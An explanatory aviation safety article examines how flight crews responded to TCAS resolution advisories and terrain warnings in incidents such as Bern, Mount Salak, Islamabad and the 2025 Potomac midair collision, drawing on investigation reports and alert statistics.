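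The controller talking to the business jet was in Geneva, handling a lower block of airspace that the Airbus was not supposed to enter. His screen had not shown the Airbus until his conflict alert sounded at 08:36:59, just as the climb RA began, and he did not know which colleague was in contact with it. He could see that it was above the business jet, so he told the business jet to descend. He based this instruction on where the two aircraft were at that moment, while TCAS used their predicted positions half a minute later. The Board considered his instruction appropriate, since he could not contact the Airbus and nobody had told him about the RAs.

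The business jet's crew read the instruction back, stopped climbing and descended at an average of about 3,400 feet per minute. By then, the controller's reason for sending them down probably no longer applied. If the Airbus descended steadily between its two recorded heights, it was near 26,400 feet when the business jet reached 26,650. The business jet was therefore already above the Airbus, and its descent took it back down through the Airbus's level. If it had kept climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it would have passed more than 1,000 feet above the Airbus.

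At 08:37:25 the controller realised that TCAS was probably active and told the crew to follow it. They answered, "yeah we follow TCAS, traffic in sight", but did not climb. The two TCAS units reversed their RAs six seconds later, at about the moment the aircraft passed each other.

The Board wrote that the crew had flown against their RA for 25 seconds, counting from the controller's instruction. Its timeline shows the business jet still climbing for the first few of those seconds, so the jet descended against the RA for about 18 seconds.

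The estimates of how close the aircraft came differ mainly in vertical separation. The radar display, which refreshed every four seconds, showed 0.6 nautical miles and 50 feet at the closest point. The Airbus's TCAS, which stored a value every second, recorded 0.6 nautical miles and 130 feet. The log of the controllers' conflict alert gave 0.52 nautical miles and 236 feet. All three put the aircraft about a kilometre apart horizontally. That distance prevented a collision, but TCAS does not control horizontal separation. The distance was probably mostly luck, because the Airbus had begun a left turn for its controller only about eight seconds earlier, and radar showed no turn by the business jet when its RA began.

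### Pilots who were responsible for the manual

Both of the business jet's pilots were managers at Hahn Air, and their duties included producing the company's operations manual. The manual required pilots to follow an RA over a conflicting instruction from a controller and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. It also reproduced part of a EUROCONTROL bulletin about Überlingen. The pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator twice in 2009 and had taken another course that included it ten weeks before the incident.

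The Board was certain that the crew knew the rule, but concluded that they had been unable to act on it because they were not familiar enough with TCAS and their training had been ineffective. It did not accept surprise as an explanation, because pilots learn such simple responses so that they can use them when surprised.

Several details support this. The pilots switched off the autopilot at the TA, which the Board thought only added to their workload. They said they had turned 20 degrees to the left when the RA came, although TCAS is designed for vertical avoidance and the radar recording shows no such turn. They also said the frequency had been too busy for them to mention the approaching aircraft, but it was in use for less than half of the last two minutes. During the RA they read back two of the controller's instructions without adding the words "TCAS RA" either time.

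Even so, unfamiliarity does not fully explain what they did, because they responded correctly to the RA and followed it until a controller told them, twice in one transmission, to descend immediately. A more specific explanation is that they had never practised refusing a controller's instruction. The Board says the 2009 simulator exercise involved dangerous traffic after take-off but does not mention a controller contradicting the RA. If there was none, they had the same gap in their preparation as the Japanese captain at Yaizu and both crews at Überlingen.

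The manual was also less absolute than the two sentences the Board quoted from it in its analysis. It described RAs as advisories that "recommend" manoeuvres, and it allowed a crew to return to its flight path once information from the controller showed that the conflict was over. Its precedence clause covered an instruction received "simultaneously" with an RA, but the controller's instruction in this case came nine seconds later. None of this overrode the manual's separate ban on descending against a climb order. But a pilot who remembered only the general sense of the text could have thought that the controller still had some authority.

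FlightGlobal compared the incident with Überlingen. In both, the pilots followed the controller instead of TCAS, but the order of events was different. At Yaizu and Überlingen, the pilots had already started the controller's manoeuvre when TCAS contradicted it. The Hahn Air crew had already started the manoeuvre TCAS ordered and abandoned it when the controller contradicted it, so reluctance to reverse a decision cannot be the reason. A tendency to obey an urgent human voice fits all three cases better.

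The Germanwings crew's situation was closer to that of the captain at Yaizu. They had just begun to level off on a controller's instruction when TCAS issued an RA to descend, and they followed it within seconds. Their choice was easier than his, though, because they only had to resume the descent they had just been making.

The Board made one safety recommendation, that controllers' equipment include an alarm for when the level selected in an aircraft differs from the level in the controller's computer. Skyguide had begun showing the selected level on its controllers' screens in 2012. This makes the original slip easier to catch, but it does not help a crew that already has an RA and a contrary instruction.

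### Crews who trusted their eyes

In other cases, crews did not follow an RA because they could see the other aircraft. On 24 May 2012, also near Bern, a Fokker 100 airliner on a visual approach and an EC145 helicopter passed 0.7 nautical miles and 75 feet apart. Controllers had told each crew about the other aircraft early on. The published summary of the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2220, serious incident (AIRPROX), F100 and E45, Bern Switzerland* (2014) attributes the conflict to the Fokker crew, who followed neither their first RA nor the revised one.

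The formal statement of causes, as reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network's *Airprox Serious incident Fokker 100 HB-JVH, Thursday 24 May 2012*, is broader and does not mention the RAs. It states that the aircraft came dangerously close despite mutual visual contact because nobody made an appropriate avoiding manoeuvre, and it gives the limits of "see and avoid" as the systemic cause. Both descriptions can be right, because the Fokker's crew had the helicopter in sight and an RA to follow, and used neither well enough to keep clear. Bern's conflict alert might have warned the controller, but it had been switched off for years.

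*TCAS RA Survey*, an article on why pilots do not follow RAs, summarises several other investigations. In November 2011, a controller who had trouble reading the altitude labels on his display cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards a Thomas Cook 757. The Finnair crew received an RA to climb but continued down, and reported that they had kept the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew were correctly following an RA to descend, which TCAS had to reverse to a climb. The summary gives no miss distance.

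The Finnair crew may well have judged the gap correctly, but their decision forced the other crew into a second manoeuvre. The other crew had to reverse direction because the Finnair aircraft was not following the climb TCAS had ordered. Even when a pilot keeps another aircraft in sight, its crew do not know what he is going to do.

Over Bulgaria in June 2016, an Airbus A320 crew left their cleared path in response to a TA alone and did not tell the controller. They also ignored the RA that followed. The other aircraft, a Boeing 737 climbing from FL340 to FL380, followed its own RA, which restored separation. The investigators found that the controllers of two blocks of airspace, one directly above the other, had not coordinated properly. Poor coordination between vertically divided teams had also contributed to an incident near Bern in 2011.

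Near Brussels in February 2018, a trainee under supervision turned a departing Embraer 195 to avoid what he thought was a conflict with a third aircraft. The turn put the Embraer in conflict with an Airbus A320. TCAS gave both crews coordinated RAs, but only one crew followed theirs. The estimated minimum separation was 400 feet vertically when the aircraft were 1.36 nautical miles apart.

### Recent encounters over Spain and the Atlantic

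Controllers have continued to speak to crews during RAs. On 18 May 2025, an Iberia Airbus A321 and a small Cessna business jet lost separation near Madrid while both were climbing to their cruising levels. According to preliminary data in *Serious incident to the planes Cessna 510 registered F-HIMC operated by Priv'air*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, the controller told one crew to climb faster to avoid traffic ahead. That crew then received an RA, and the controller gave it more instructions while it was flying the manoeuvre. The Aviation Safety Network's *Airprox Serious incident Airbus A321-251NX EC-NIA, Sunday 18 May 2025* reports that the crew carried out the manoeuvre. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, is the responsible authority.

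CIAIAC is also investigating an encounter on 10 July 2026 in which both crews appear to have complied. At about 01:23 UTC, an Iberia A321XLR from Recife to Madrid and an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 from Madrid to São Paulo were heading towards each other on the same airway at FL360. They were about 70 nautical miles off Western Sahara, in oceanic airspace managed from the Canary Islands.

FlyMag's *Opposite-Direction Conflict at FL360 Triggers Dual TCAS Advisories Over Atlantic* reports the sequence from CIAIAC's opening notice. The Iberia crew received a TA and then an RA to descend, and went down about 500 feet. The Air Europa crew received an RA to climb and went up about 400 feet. Both crews then received TCAS instructions to level off and a "clear of conflict" announcement. Nobody was hurt, and both aircraft flew on to their destinations.

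The two movements add up to 900 feet, more than TCAS is normally designed to produce at cruising levels. That would be expected if both crews responded promptly and TCAS then weakened its instructions. The total does not show how close the aircraft came, because neither the timing of the manoeuvres nor the horizontal distance between the aircraft is public.

Why the two aircraft were at the same level is also unsettled. Aero Corner's *Iberia and Air Europa Jets Take Evasive Action in Head-On Atlantic Near-Miss* cites CIAIAC as saying that both had clearance to fly at 36,000 feet. According to FlyMag, the investigation (IN-017/2026) still has to establish what the clearances were, and the possibilities include a misheard instruction and poor coordination between controllers. The controllers' union SPICA made the event public on 17 July, La Voz de Lanzarote reported, and a member of the Spanish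 parliament then asked the government how it could have happened.

According to the headline of the article about her question, *El aviso que evitó el choque de aviones cerca de Canarias* (Fumero, 2026), the warning came 1 minute and 20 seconds before the planes would have collided. At this height, that is too early for an RA or even a TA.

Both crews followed their coordinated RAs, and the system worked. However, neither crew is known to have received a contrary controller instruction like those given at Yaizu and Überlingen.

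### What the rule removed and what it left

The 2003 procedures removed the gaps and contradictions in ICAO's guidance that had left the crews at Yaizu and Überlingen without a clear answer. The Hahn Air pilots had clear guidance, so the Swiss investigators looked for the cause in their training. Controllers know the rule too. The Geneva controller ordered a descent, then withdrew it in favour of TCAS 17 seconds later, although he was only guessing that an RA was active.

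He had to guess because controllers still could not see RAs. As at Überlingen, he had also given a firm order based on an incomplete picture of the traffic, with no sign that he was unsure.

A report from the crew can make up for some of this. Near Bern, the Airbus crew told Zurich about their RA 15 seconds after it began, and the controller gave them no further instructions until the danger had passed. The business jet's crew did not report theirs, and their controller then told them to make a right turn that tended to bring the two aircraft closer together.

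## Terrain warnings that crews dismissed: Mount Salak 2012 and Islamabad 2010

At Yaizu, Überlingen and Bern, crews flew against TCAS after a controller had given them a contrary instruction. Despite terrain warnings, the crews at Islamabad in 2010 and Mount Salak in West Java in 2012 each flew a working airliner into a mountain, a type of accident called controlled flight into terrain. No controller had told them to ignore the warnings, and no other aircraft was involved.

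### How the system looks ahead

The ground proximity warning systems of the 1970s relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures the height directly below the aircraft, so their warnings of steeply rising ground came late. A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) also uses the aircraft's position, ideally from GPS, and a stored database of terrain, obstacles and runways. It projects the flight path forward and compares it with the stored heights. Honeywell's version, the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), computes two envelopes ahead of the aircraft, according to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019). Terrain inside the first envelope triggers a caution, and terrain inside the second triggers a warning to "pull up". According to the American business aviation association NBAA, crews get 30 to 120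 seconds' notice.

The response to a "PULL UP" warning is much more forceful than a TCAS climb, which takes about 2 degrees of pitch at cruising speed. SKYbrary's *Response to a "PULL UP" Warning* (2025) tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot, set take-off thrust and raise the nose until the aircraft is close to its stall warning, typically at about 20 degrees. They should keep climbing until they are certain they are clear of terrain.

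Responding to a TAWS warning differs from responding to TCAS mainly in that a prompt climb does not depend on a second crew, whose aircraft could cancel the maneuver by moving the same way. A TAWS warning can still be wrong if the position, the altitude or the database is wrong, and a crew in cloud cannot check any of these by looking outside.

### Thirty-eight seconds near Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet took off from Jakarta's Halim airport to demonstrate the new airliner to potential customers. One of their representatives sat in the cockpit's spare seat. The plane hit Mount Salak 13 minutes later, killing all 45 people aboard. The Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) reconstructs the flight from the cockpit voice and flight data recorders.

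The crew had flown a similar demonstration that morning. On that first flight, they turned back about 20 nautical miles from the airport and stayed at 10,000 feet (Lacagnina, 2013, *Circle of Confusion*). This time they were going to land in the opposite direction and were too high, so they asked to descend to 6,000 feet and circle to the right. The published minimum altitude was 6,900 feet within 25 nautical miles of the airport and 13,200 feet beyond that. Their chart gave the mountain's height but little other information about the terrain.

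The controller approved both requests. He was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant or supervisor, and thought this one was a military jet because a colleague had entered it in the computer as a Sukhoi Su-30 fighter. His radar system could warn of aircraft below a safe altitude, but nobody had entered data on the terrain around Mount Salak.

While the aircraft circled, the captain showed his guest the terrain display. They were heading northeast, towards the sea, and the captain said there was "no problem with terrain, at this moment". The guest replied, "Ya, it's flat." Mount Salak was behind them, and the copilot had earlier remarked on dark cloud in that direction.

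The captain had set the autopilot to a heading of 174 degrees, almost due south. While the pilots and their guest talked about fuel consumption, the aircraft reached that heading and stopped turning. The copilot evidently thought they were still circling, because he said he would call the controller once the turn was complete. They flew south for about 50 seconds while they worked out the way back to Halim.

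| Time (UTC) | Seconds to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 07:32:44 | 42 | Captain selects a new heading; the autopilot begins a right turn |
| 07:32:48 | 38 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 07:32:50 to 07:32:56 | 36 to 30 | "Avoid terrain" six times; the copilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 07:32:58 | 28 | Captain switches off the look-ahead warnings and says, "may be ... data base" |
| 07:33:12 | 14 | Latest time for a successful recovery, according to simulator tests |
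| 07:33:19 | 7 | "Gear not down"; captain briefly raises the nose, which disconnects the autopilot |
| 07:33:26 | 0 | Recording ends |

The first warning probably came only when the aircraft began to turn because of how TAWS scans the terrain ahead. In straight flight, this model scans a narrow strip that widens by 1.5 degrees on each side, so that hills beside the route do not cause unnecessary alerts. In a turn, it also scans the ground the aircraft is turning towards. In the simulator, the dangerous terrain appeared between headings of 190 and 230 degrees, to the right of the aircraft's southward path. The "avoid terrain" call meant that a straight climb might not be enough and the crew might also have to turn.

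Test pilots from Sukhoi and a Russian flight research institute repeated the flight in a simulator, using the same terrain database. They found that TAWS had worked properly and that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning. Sukhoi had an interest in showing that its aircraft had not failed, but the database did have the mountain in the right place. The 24-second figure may overstate how long a surprised crew would have had to respond, because the test pilots knew what was coming.

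The captain switched off the warnings ten seconds after the first one, when he still had 14 seconds to save the aircraft. Switching them off also removed the red terrain from both pilots' displays, and neither pilot spoke for 20 seconds.

The older downward-looking functions stayed on, but the recordings contain no warning from them. The ridge rose at about 85 degrees, so a radio altimeter probably could detect almost none of the rise until the last moment. "Gear not down" came from a separate system that reminds crews to lower the wheels when they are less than 800 feet above the ground. It was another sign of high terrain, but it came seven seconds too late.

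### A database error as an explanation

The captain had been the lead test pilot for the certification of the Superjet's TAWS in 2010 and 2011, and had taken part in nine test flights totaling almost 24 hours. The Committee did not connect this experience with his decision. The experience may have made him more likely to think of a database error, since a test pilot's job includes looking for faults.

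The equipment manual partly supported switching the warnings off. It required immediate action after a red warning, but it also allowed pilots to inhibit the look-ahead function if they doubted its reliability, and to contact the manufacturer afterwards. Another passage recommended inhibiting it at airports known to produce false alerts. A sensible reading is that crews should deal with the danger before dealing with a faulty system, but the manual did not state that sequence explicitly. The TCAS guide on which the Tupolev crew's training was based had a similar weakness.

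The Committee recommended better training in responding to warnings, better terrain information for crews and a review of demonstration flights. Sukhoi retrained its test pilots. None of the recommendations dealt with the manual's permission to switch off the look-ahead warnings.

### Twenty-one alerts near Islamabad

On 28 July 2010 Airblue flight 202, an Airbus A321 from Karachi, crashed into the Margalla Hills near Islamabad, killing all 152 people aboard. The crew were making a circling approach, in which pilots descend towards the airport on one path and then fly round it by eye to land on another runway. They must stay inside an area checked for obstacles. According to SKYbrary's *A321, vicinity Islamabad Pakistan, 2010*, the aircraft went 3 nautical miles beyond that area. The crew had programmed a non-standard route into the navigation computer, and the aircraft crashed close to one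 of the route's waypoints.

TAWS produced 21 alerts in the last 70 seconds. Five "terrain ahead" cautions and 13 "terrain ahead, pull up" warnings were based on the database. The other three were one caution and the last two alerts, both "pull up" warnings. These came from older functions that measure the approaching ground directly, so a database error could not have explained them.

The crew left one question unanswered while the first officer asked the captain what to say. Immediately afterwards, less than a minute before the crash, the tower controller asked whether they could see the ground. Both pilots replied that they were "visual with the ground", which did not mean that they could see the hills ahead.

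The first officer then said, "Sir terrain ahead is coming." The captain answered that they were turning left, but the Pakistani investigators wrote, in a passage quoted by the newspaper Dawn, that the aircraft was not turning. The captain was only rotating the heading selector. When an Airbus is following a programmed route, turning this knob selects a new heading, but the autopilot does not fly it until the pilot also pulls the knob. The first officer went on to urge the captain to turn left and pull up.

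The investigators concluded that the first officer understood how important it was to act on the alerts. They also found that he had become submissive after the captain quizzed him and spoke to him harshly earlier in the flight. He identified the danger and the remedy but did not take control.

### Two captains who thought the turn was under control

Both captains had lost track of what the autopilot was doing. The Sukhoi had stopped turning while its crew thought it was still circling, and the Airbus had not begun the turn that its captain thought he had ordered. Entertaining a customer distracted the Sukhoi captain, while a difficult approach and questions from the tower distracted the Airbus captain.

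The Sukhoi's captain did not expect high ground because he had just looked at a display that showed none, and an Indonesian guest had agreed with him. When the terrain warning contradicted this, he blamed a database fault. This was dangerous because it gave him a reason to switch off the system that could have proved him wrong.

The Airblue captain's answer suggests that he believed the warnings and thought he was already avoiding the terrain. A pilot who thinks he is solving the problem may treat each new warning as a reminder of something he already knows. But a "pull up" warning requires an immediate climb, so a left turn alone would have been inadequate even if it had begun.

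Rank also mattered differently in the two crashes. The Sukhoi's copilot was 44 and had about 3,300 flying hours, compared with the captain's 10,300. He seems to have been as surprised as the captain, and there is no sign that he had a better explanation, so a more equal cockpit might have made little difference. At Islamabad, one could have saved the aircraft, because the first officer knew what to do. His position resembled that of the Tupolev's copilot at Überlingen.

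The investigators also explained the two accidents differently. In the Indonesian Committee's account, the captain responded to TAWS as he did because the crew did not know about the mountains. It attributed their ignorance to poor charts, an inadequate briefing and the guest's remark, and listed the distraction and the missing radar safeguards as separate factors. The Jakarta Post (2012) summarised the finding as pilot error, though it quoted the Committee's chief, Tatang Kurniadi, telling reporters that the pilots had made "errors that were triggered by the environment".

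The Pakistani report concluded that the crew had "failed to display superior judgment and professional skills", but this does not explain why an experienced captain did not respond to 15 "pull up" warnings. In March 2013 Pakistan's Civil Aviation Authority gave the Peshawar High Court a second report, which also held air traffic control staff responsible and described the controller as inexperienced (The Express Tribune's *Airblue crash re-investigation* (2013)).

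Unnamed sources told The Express Tribune that ICAO experts had criticised the original report's treatment of the weather and communications. According to the sources, the experts were also concerned that the investigation board belonged to the authority that ran aviation. That concern is reasonable when a report blames two dead pilots, but it does not make the recorded warnings or the captain's reply less reliable.

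### How often the warnings have been wrong

Pilots have had reason to doubt terrain warnings. The UK Civil Aviation Authority examined reports and flight data from April 2005 to March 2006 and found about seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one, according to Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. The flight data contained 54 "hard" warnings, which call for a pull-up, and the regulator judged 12 of them genuine. That is a ratio of 3.5 to one, so the higher ratio presumably also includes the pilots' reports.

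The same study estimated about 26 hard warnings per million flights, so most pilots would never get one in their careers, and few could learn from their own experience that such warnings are usually wrong. Because the warnings are so rare, a "pull up" can also shock pilots into looking for the reason instead of reacting, as FlightGlobal pointed out. However, in all 12 genuine cases in the British data, the crews responded well within the expected time.

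The Sukhoi captain's theory was also a reasonable guess about a typical alert. Honeywell analysed data from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and 2012, and IATA published the resulting breakdown of what caused the look-ahead alerts.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Destination runway missing from the database | 44% |
| Error in the position from the flight management system | 13% |
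| Manoeuvring close to terrain in visual flight | 12% |
| Terrain data too coarse or wrong | 12% |
| Altimeter set to read height above the airfield, without GPS-based correction | 9% |
| GPS anomaly | 3% |
| Runway data wrong | 3% |
| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
| Other causes, including altimeter error | 2% |

Database problems caused about 59% of these alerts, while premature descent or flight towards terrain caused only 2%. But when a runway is missing from the database, the alert occurs as a crew descends to land there, because the system treats the landing as a descent into open ground. The Sukhoi was 28 nautical miles from its airport and was not approaching any runway. It was also below the published minimum altitude and near cloud. Those facts made a real mountain much more likely than the average figures suggest. Even if a false alert had still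 been more likely, an unnecessary climb would have done very little harm compared with ignoring a correct warning.

Some people in the industry thought the proportion of false warnings was exaggerated. A letter in Flight Safety Foundation's *TAWS/EGPWS Misunderstandings* (2006) argued that companies analysing flight data were dismissing warnings as faults without justification. The letter estimated that the system had probably saved more than 100 aircraft, while Honeywell counted over 30. The higher figure was one person's estimate, but analysts do have to decide which warnings count as false, and they can wrongly dismiss a real warning just as pilots can.

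### What reduced the unwanted warnings

Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who created EGPWS, did not dispute the British figures. He told FlightGlobal that database errors caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings, and that Honeywell already issued free database updates three times a year. Honeywell now releases an update every 56 days.

In *Indispensable Upgrades*, Bateman (2008) also recommended that airlines install new software and connect GPS directly to the warning unit, so that the unit could calculate altitude without depending on a correctly set pressure altimeter. With all of these measures in place, he wrote, crews got fewer than one unwanted alert in 20,000 flights. That limit, equal to 50 per million, is higher than the British figure of 26, probably because Bateman was counting cautions as well as "pull up" warnings.

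Bateman reported that many airlines had never updated their database, and that more than half of the 18,000 large jets with EGPWS had no direct GPS connection. An outdated system could also fail to give a warning that the crew needed. In 2006 a Mexicana Airbus A319 received no alert before it clipped power lines on its approach to Zacatecas, Mexico. According to Bateman, current software and GPS would have given its crew more than 30 seconds' notice.

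Newer equipment nearly eliminated the alerts that older functions issue when the ground seems to be approaching too fast. In Honeywell's data, 98% of these alerts came from aircraft with older software, no GPS or no GPS-based altitude. Regional safety data presented at ICAO in 2016 showed the same pattern. But relying on GPS has created another weakness, because signal interference can give TAWS a wrong position. In 2025, IATA advised crews to report interference at once and still respond immediately to warnings.

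### When a crew may disregard a warning

The exceptions are narrow and mostly depend on what pilots can see. The American accident investigation board recommended an immediate response unless the crew could instantly check their distance from the terrain by eye (NTSB, 1981). It did so partly because it believed better designs had "virtually eliminated nuisance warnings", but British data 25 years later did not support that belief.

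Under IATA's guidance, crews flying at night or in cloud should respond immediately to cautions as well as warnings, without stopping to diagnose them. In daylight and clear weather, they should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe.

According to SKYbrary, some airlines allow pilots not to pull up in two situations. In the first, the aircraft is definitely above the minimum safe altitude. In the second, it is below 1,000 feet on a stable final approach with the runway in sight and the landing checklist complete, and both pilots can see immediately that they are in no danger. Neither exception would have covered either flight. The Sukhoi was too low and not on final approach. The Airblue crew were outside the protected area, were not on final approach and did not agree that they were safe.

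Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reported that Honeywell's Yasuo Ishihara had expected pilots to react faster and more often to "pull up" than to milder alerts. In the recorded flights, pilots responded at similar rates to most alerts, and most often took about two seconds to react whichever alert they heard. Ishihara cautioned that the recordings did not include the time of day or the weather, so many pilots may have been looking at the ground in clear daylight and may not have been required to respond.

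Richard Meikle, who leads NBAA's working group on terrain accidents, said that response rates to terrain warnings in business aviation were "generally quite poor" by day and night, in visual and instrument conditions (NBAA, 2026). He suspected that some crews thought they had more time than they did, or did not believe the warnings. Some pilots also switch off the audible alerts because they find them a nuisance. Flying magazine reported that the FAA had warned against this after fatal accidents, including one in Alaska in 2015.

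Even so, NBAA credits TAWS with a 98% fall in airline terrain accidents over two decades. The UK regulator proposed a simulator exercise to make crews respond faster. In clear visibility, pilots deliberately fly on after the first caution so that they can see how close the ground is when "pull up" sounds. Cloud kept Airblue's captain and the Sukhoi's crew from seeing this.

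## Washington, January 2025: a collision below the height at which the system gives orders

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet from Wichita, was landing in Washington on the night of 29 January 2025 when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 280 feet above the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. Unlike the crews near Mount Salak and Islamabad, who flew on despite warnings that told them what to do, the jet's crew got no such instruction.

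The jet's TCAS had detected the helicopter, but TCAS gives no resolution advisories that close to the ground. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) concluded that the equipment had worked as designed. Keeping the aircraft apart depended on a busy controller and on a helicopter instructor who twice reported seeing the jet.

### Where the advisories stop

TCAS drops its advisories in stages as an aircraft gets lower.

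| Height above the ground | What TCAS no longer gives below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | "Increase descent" |
| 1,100 feet | "Descend" |
| 1,000 feet | Any RA |
| 500 feet | The spoken part of a TA |

The exact heights vary by about 100 feet. For a descending aircraft, RAs stop at 900 feet and spoken alerts stop at 400 feet, though the word "TRAFFIC" still appears on the pilots' display.

The ban on all RAs near the ground is meant to prevent nuisance alerts, not to stop TCAS from ordering a low aircraft to descend into the ground. Under the original limits, aircraft waiting to take off set off RAs in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now ignore many of the waiting aircraft, but nobody lowered the limits in response.

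Flight 5342 was at 448 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision. The helicopter was 1.05 nautical miles away and the two aircraft were closing at about 200 knots, which gives a tau of 19 seconds. The threshold for a traffic advisory at this height is about 20 seconds. The jet was descending at about 8 feet per second, so six seconds later it would have been too low for the voice alert.

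Neither pilot mentioned the alert. Their airline followed the usual rule that crews do not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The captain was turning left to line up with the runway in a gusting wind, and the first officer was monitoring the approach and another aircraft that was taking off. If the first officer had checked the traffic display, he would have known to look straight ahead and slightly down, but for the next nine seconds the helicopter's lights were probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it. The pilots reacted about one second before impact.

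Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what height RAs stop, and only one knew. A pilot who does not know could take the absence of an RA to mean that the traffic is not a serious threat.

### The wrong light

When a pilot reports seeing another aircraft, a controller can approve visual separation, which makes that pilot responsible for staying clear. No minimum distance then applies. Without visual separation, the controller in Washington would have had to keep the helicopter at least 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically from the jet.

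One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners that evening, although enough staff were present to split the work. He used a separate frequency for each group, so the two crews could hear him but not each other. To make room for departures, he had asked flight 5342 to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. This meant circling to approach from the southeast, across the helicopter's route.

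Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a CRJ south of the Wilson Bridge, "circling runway three three". Because of interference, the crew did not hear the word "circling". The instructor, who was evaluating the pilot at the controls, replied almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation.

The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airliners approaching from the south. From the helicopter, each was only a point of light. When investigators later viewed similar traffic through night vision goggles, they could see aircraft more than 16 miles away but found it hard to tell which was closest to the bridge. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals used runway 33, so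 he would have expected traffic on the approach to runway 1.

The controller's conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the CRJ in sight, but did not say where it was. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the instruction. The instructor again reported the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

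Six seconds before impact, the instructor told the pilot to move left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking." Moving left would have taken them farther from aircraft approaching runway 1, but Flight 5342 was coming from the left.

The jet's crew could hear the controller's side of this exchange, which suggested that the helicopter crew could see them and would stay clear. The recordings do not show whether flight 5342's pilots paid attention to it. One PSA captain told investigators that he trusted the tower "one hundred percent" and would still trust it if he got a TA on that approach.

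### Why the Board criticised visual separation

The NTSB found causes beyond the instructor's mistake. It named as a probable cause the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, along with the agency's failure to review the route or act on warnings about it. It also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively. The limits of the alerting equipment on both aircraft were a contributing factor.

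Visual separation leaves pilots very little time to avoid a collision. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and get their own aircraft to respond. In a mathematical model cited by the NTSB, the chance that a pilot has seen an aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight reaches 85 per cent only 12 seconds before a collision. Over the Potomac it was dark and the aircraft were closing much faster.

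The practice had also become a habit. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a controller's traffic call before seeing the aircraft if he knew it was far away. In November 2024, FAA evaluators heard a controller tell landing crews that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter crews had said so. The NTSB counted 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which an aeroplane and a helicopter on this route or the adjoining one came within 500 feet of each other.

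The helicopter was also flying above the route's 200-foot limit. Its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within the permitted tolerances, so the crew would have thought they were complying. Even a helicopter flying at the limit could pass within 75 feet of a jet landing on runway 33, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), which covers a National Academies review of the airspace.

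### Alerts the crews could have had

Many aircraft broadcast their GPS position about once a second, a function called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can show those aircraft on a cockpit display, with arrows for their direction of travel. Neither the jet nor the helicopter had such a display built in. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to an ADS-B In receiver on the jet.

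The NTSB calculated when various systems would have alerted the crews. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, investigators calculated that if the helicopter had carried ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, an alert would have come 73 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before collision | Recipient | Alert | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | Helicopter crew | ACAS X traffic alert | No, not fitted |
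| 59 | Jet crew | ADS-B In: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | No, not fitted |
| 48 | Helicopter crew | Tablet application: traffic ahead, 2 miles, 500 feet above | Possibly on screen, but not audible |
| 35 | Jet crew | ADS-B In: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | No, not fitted |
| 27 | Jet crew | ACAS X traffic advisory | No, not fitted |
| 26 | Controller | Conflict alert | Yes |
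| 19 | Jet crew | TCAS traffic advisory | Yes |

The helicopter's pilots carried tablets that could display traffic, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. Other pilots in the unit said they did not watch the tablets on these low routes because flying took too much attention.

An earlier alert would have helped the jet's crew partly because they were less busy earlier in the approach. Investigators had two PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator and rate their workload from 1 to 10. One captain rated it 3 at the start of the circling turn and 5 when lining up with the runway. When the investigators added a TA near the end, both pilots in the other crew rated the workload 7, which is not tolerable on that scale. By the time their captain had begun looking for the traffic, the aircraft was too high, and he decided to abandon the landing.

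The ADS-B In alerts also give the traffic's direction, so pilots can look outside without first checking a display. But the alerts do not tell pilots how to avoid the traffic, and the crew would still have had to find the helicopter against the city lights.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), testified that "there are technologies that are readily available" that could have prevented the collision. ADS-B In was generally available, and American Airlines had it on more than 300 Airbus A321s. But no certified ADS-B In product was approved for installation in the CRJ700 at the time.

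### What a lower limit would gain

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment and limits. It ran each case at least 100 times, varying the errors in the position data. Because the simulation did not model the size of the aircraft, it counted near collisions, in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

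| Change | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS X on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS X on the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

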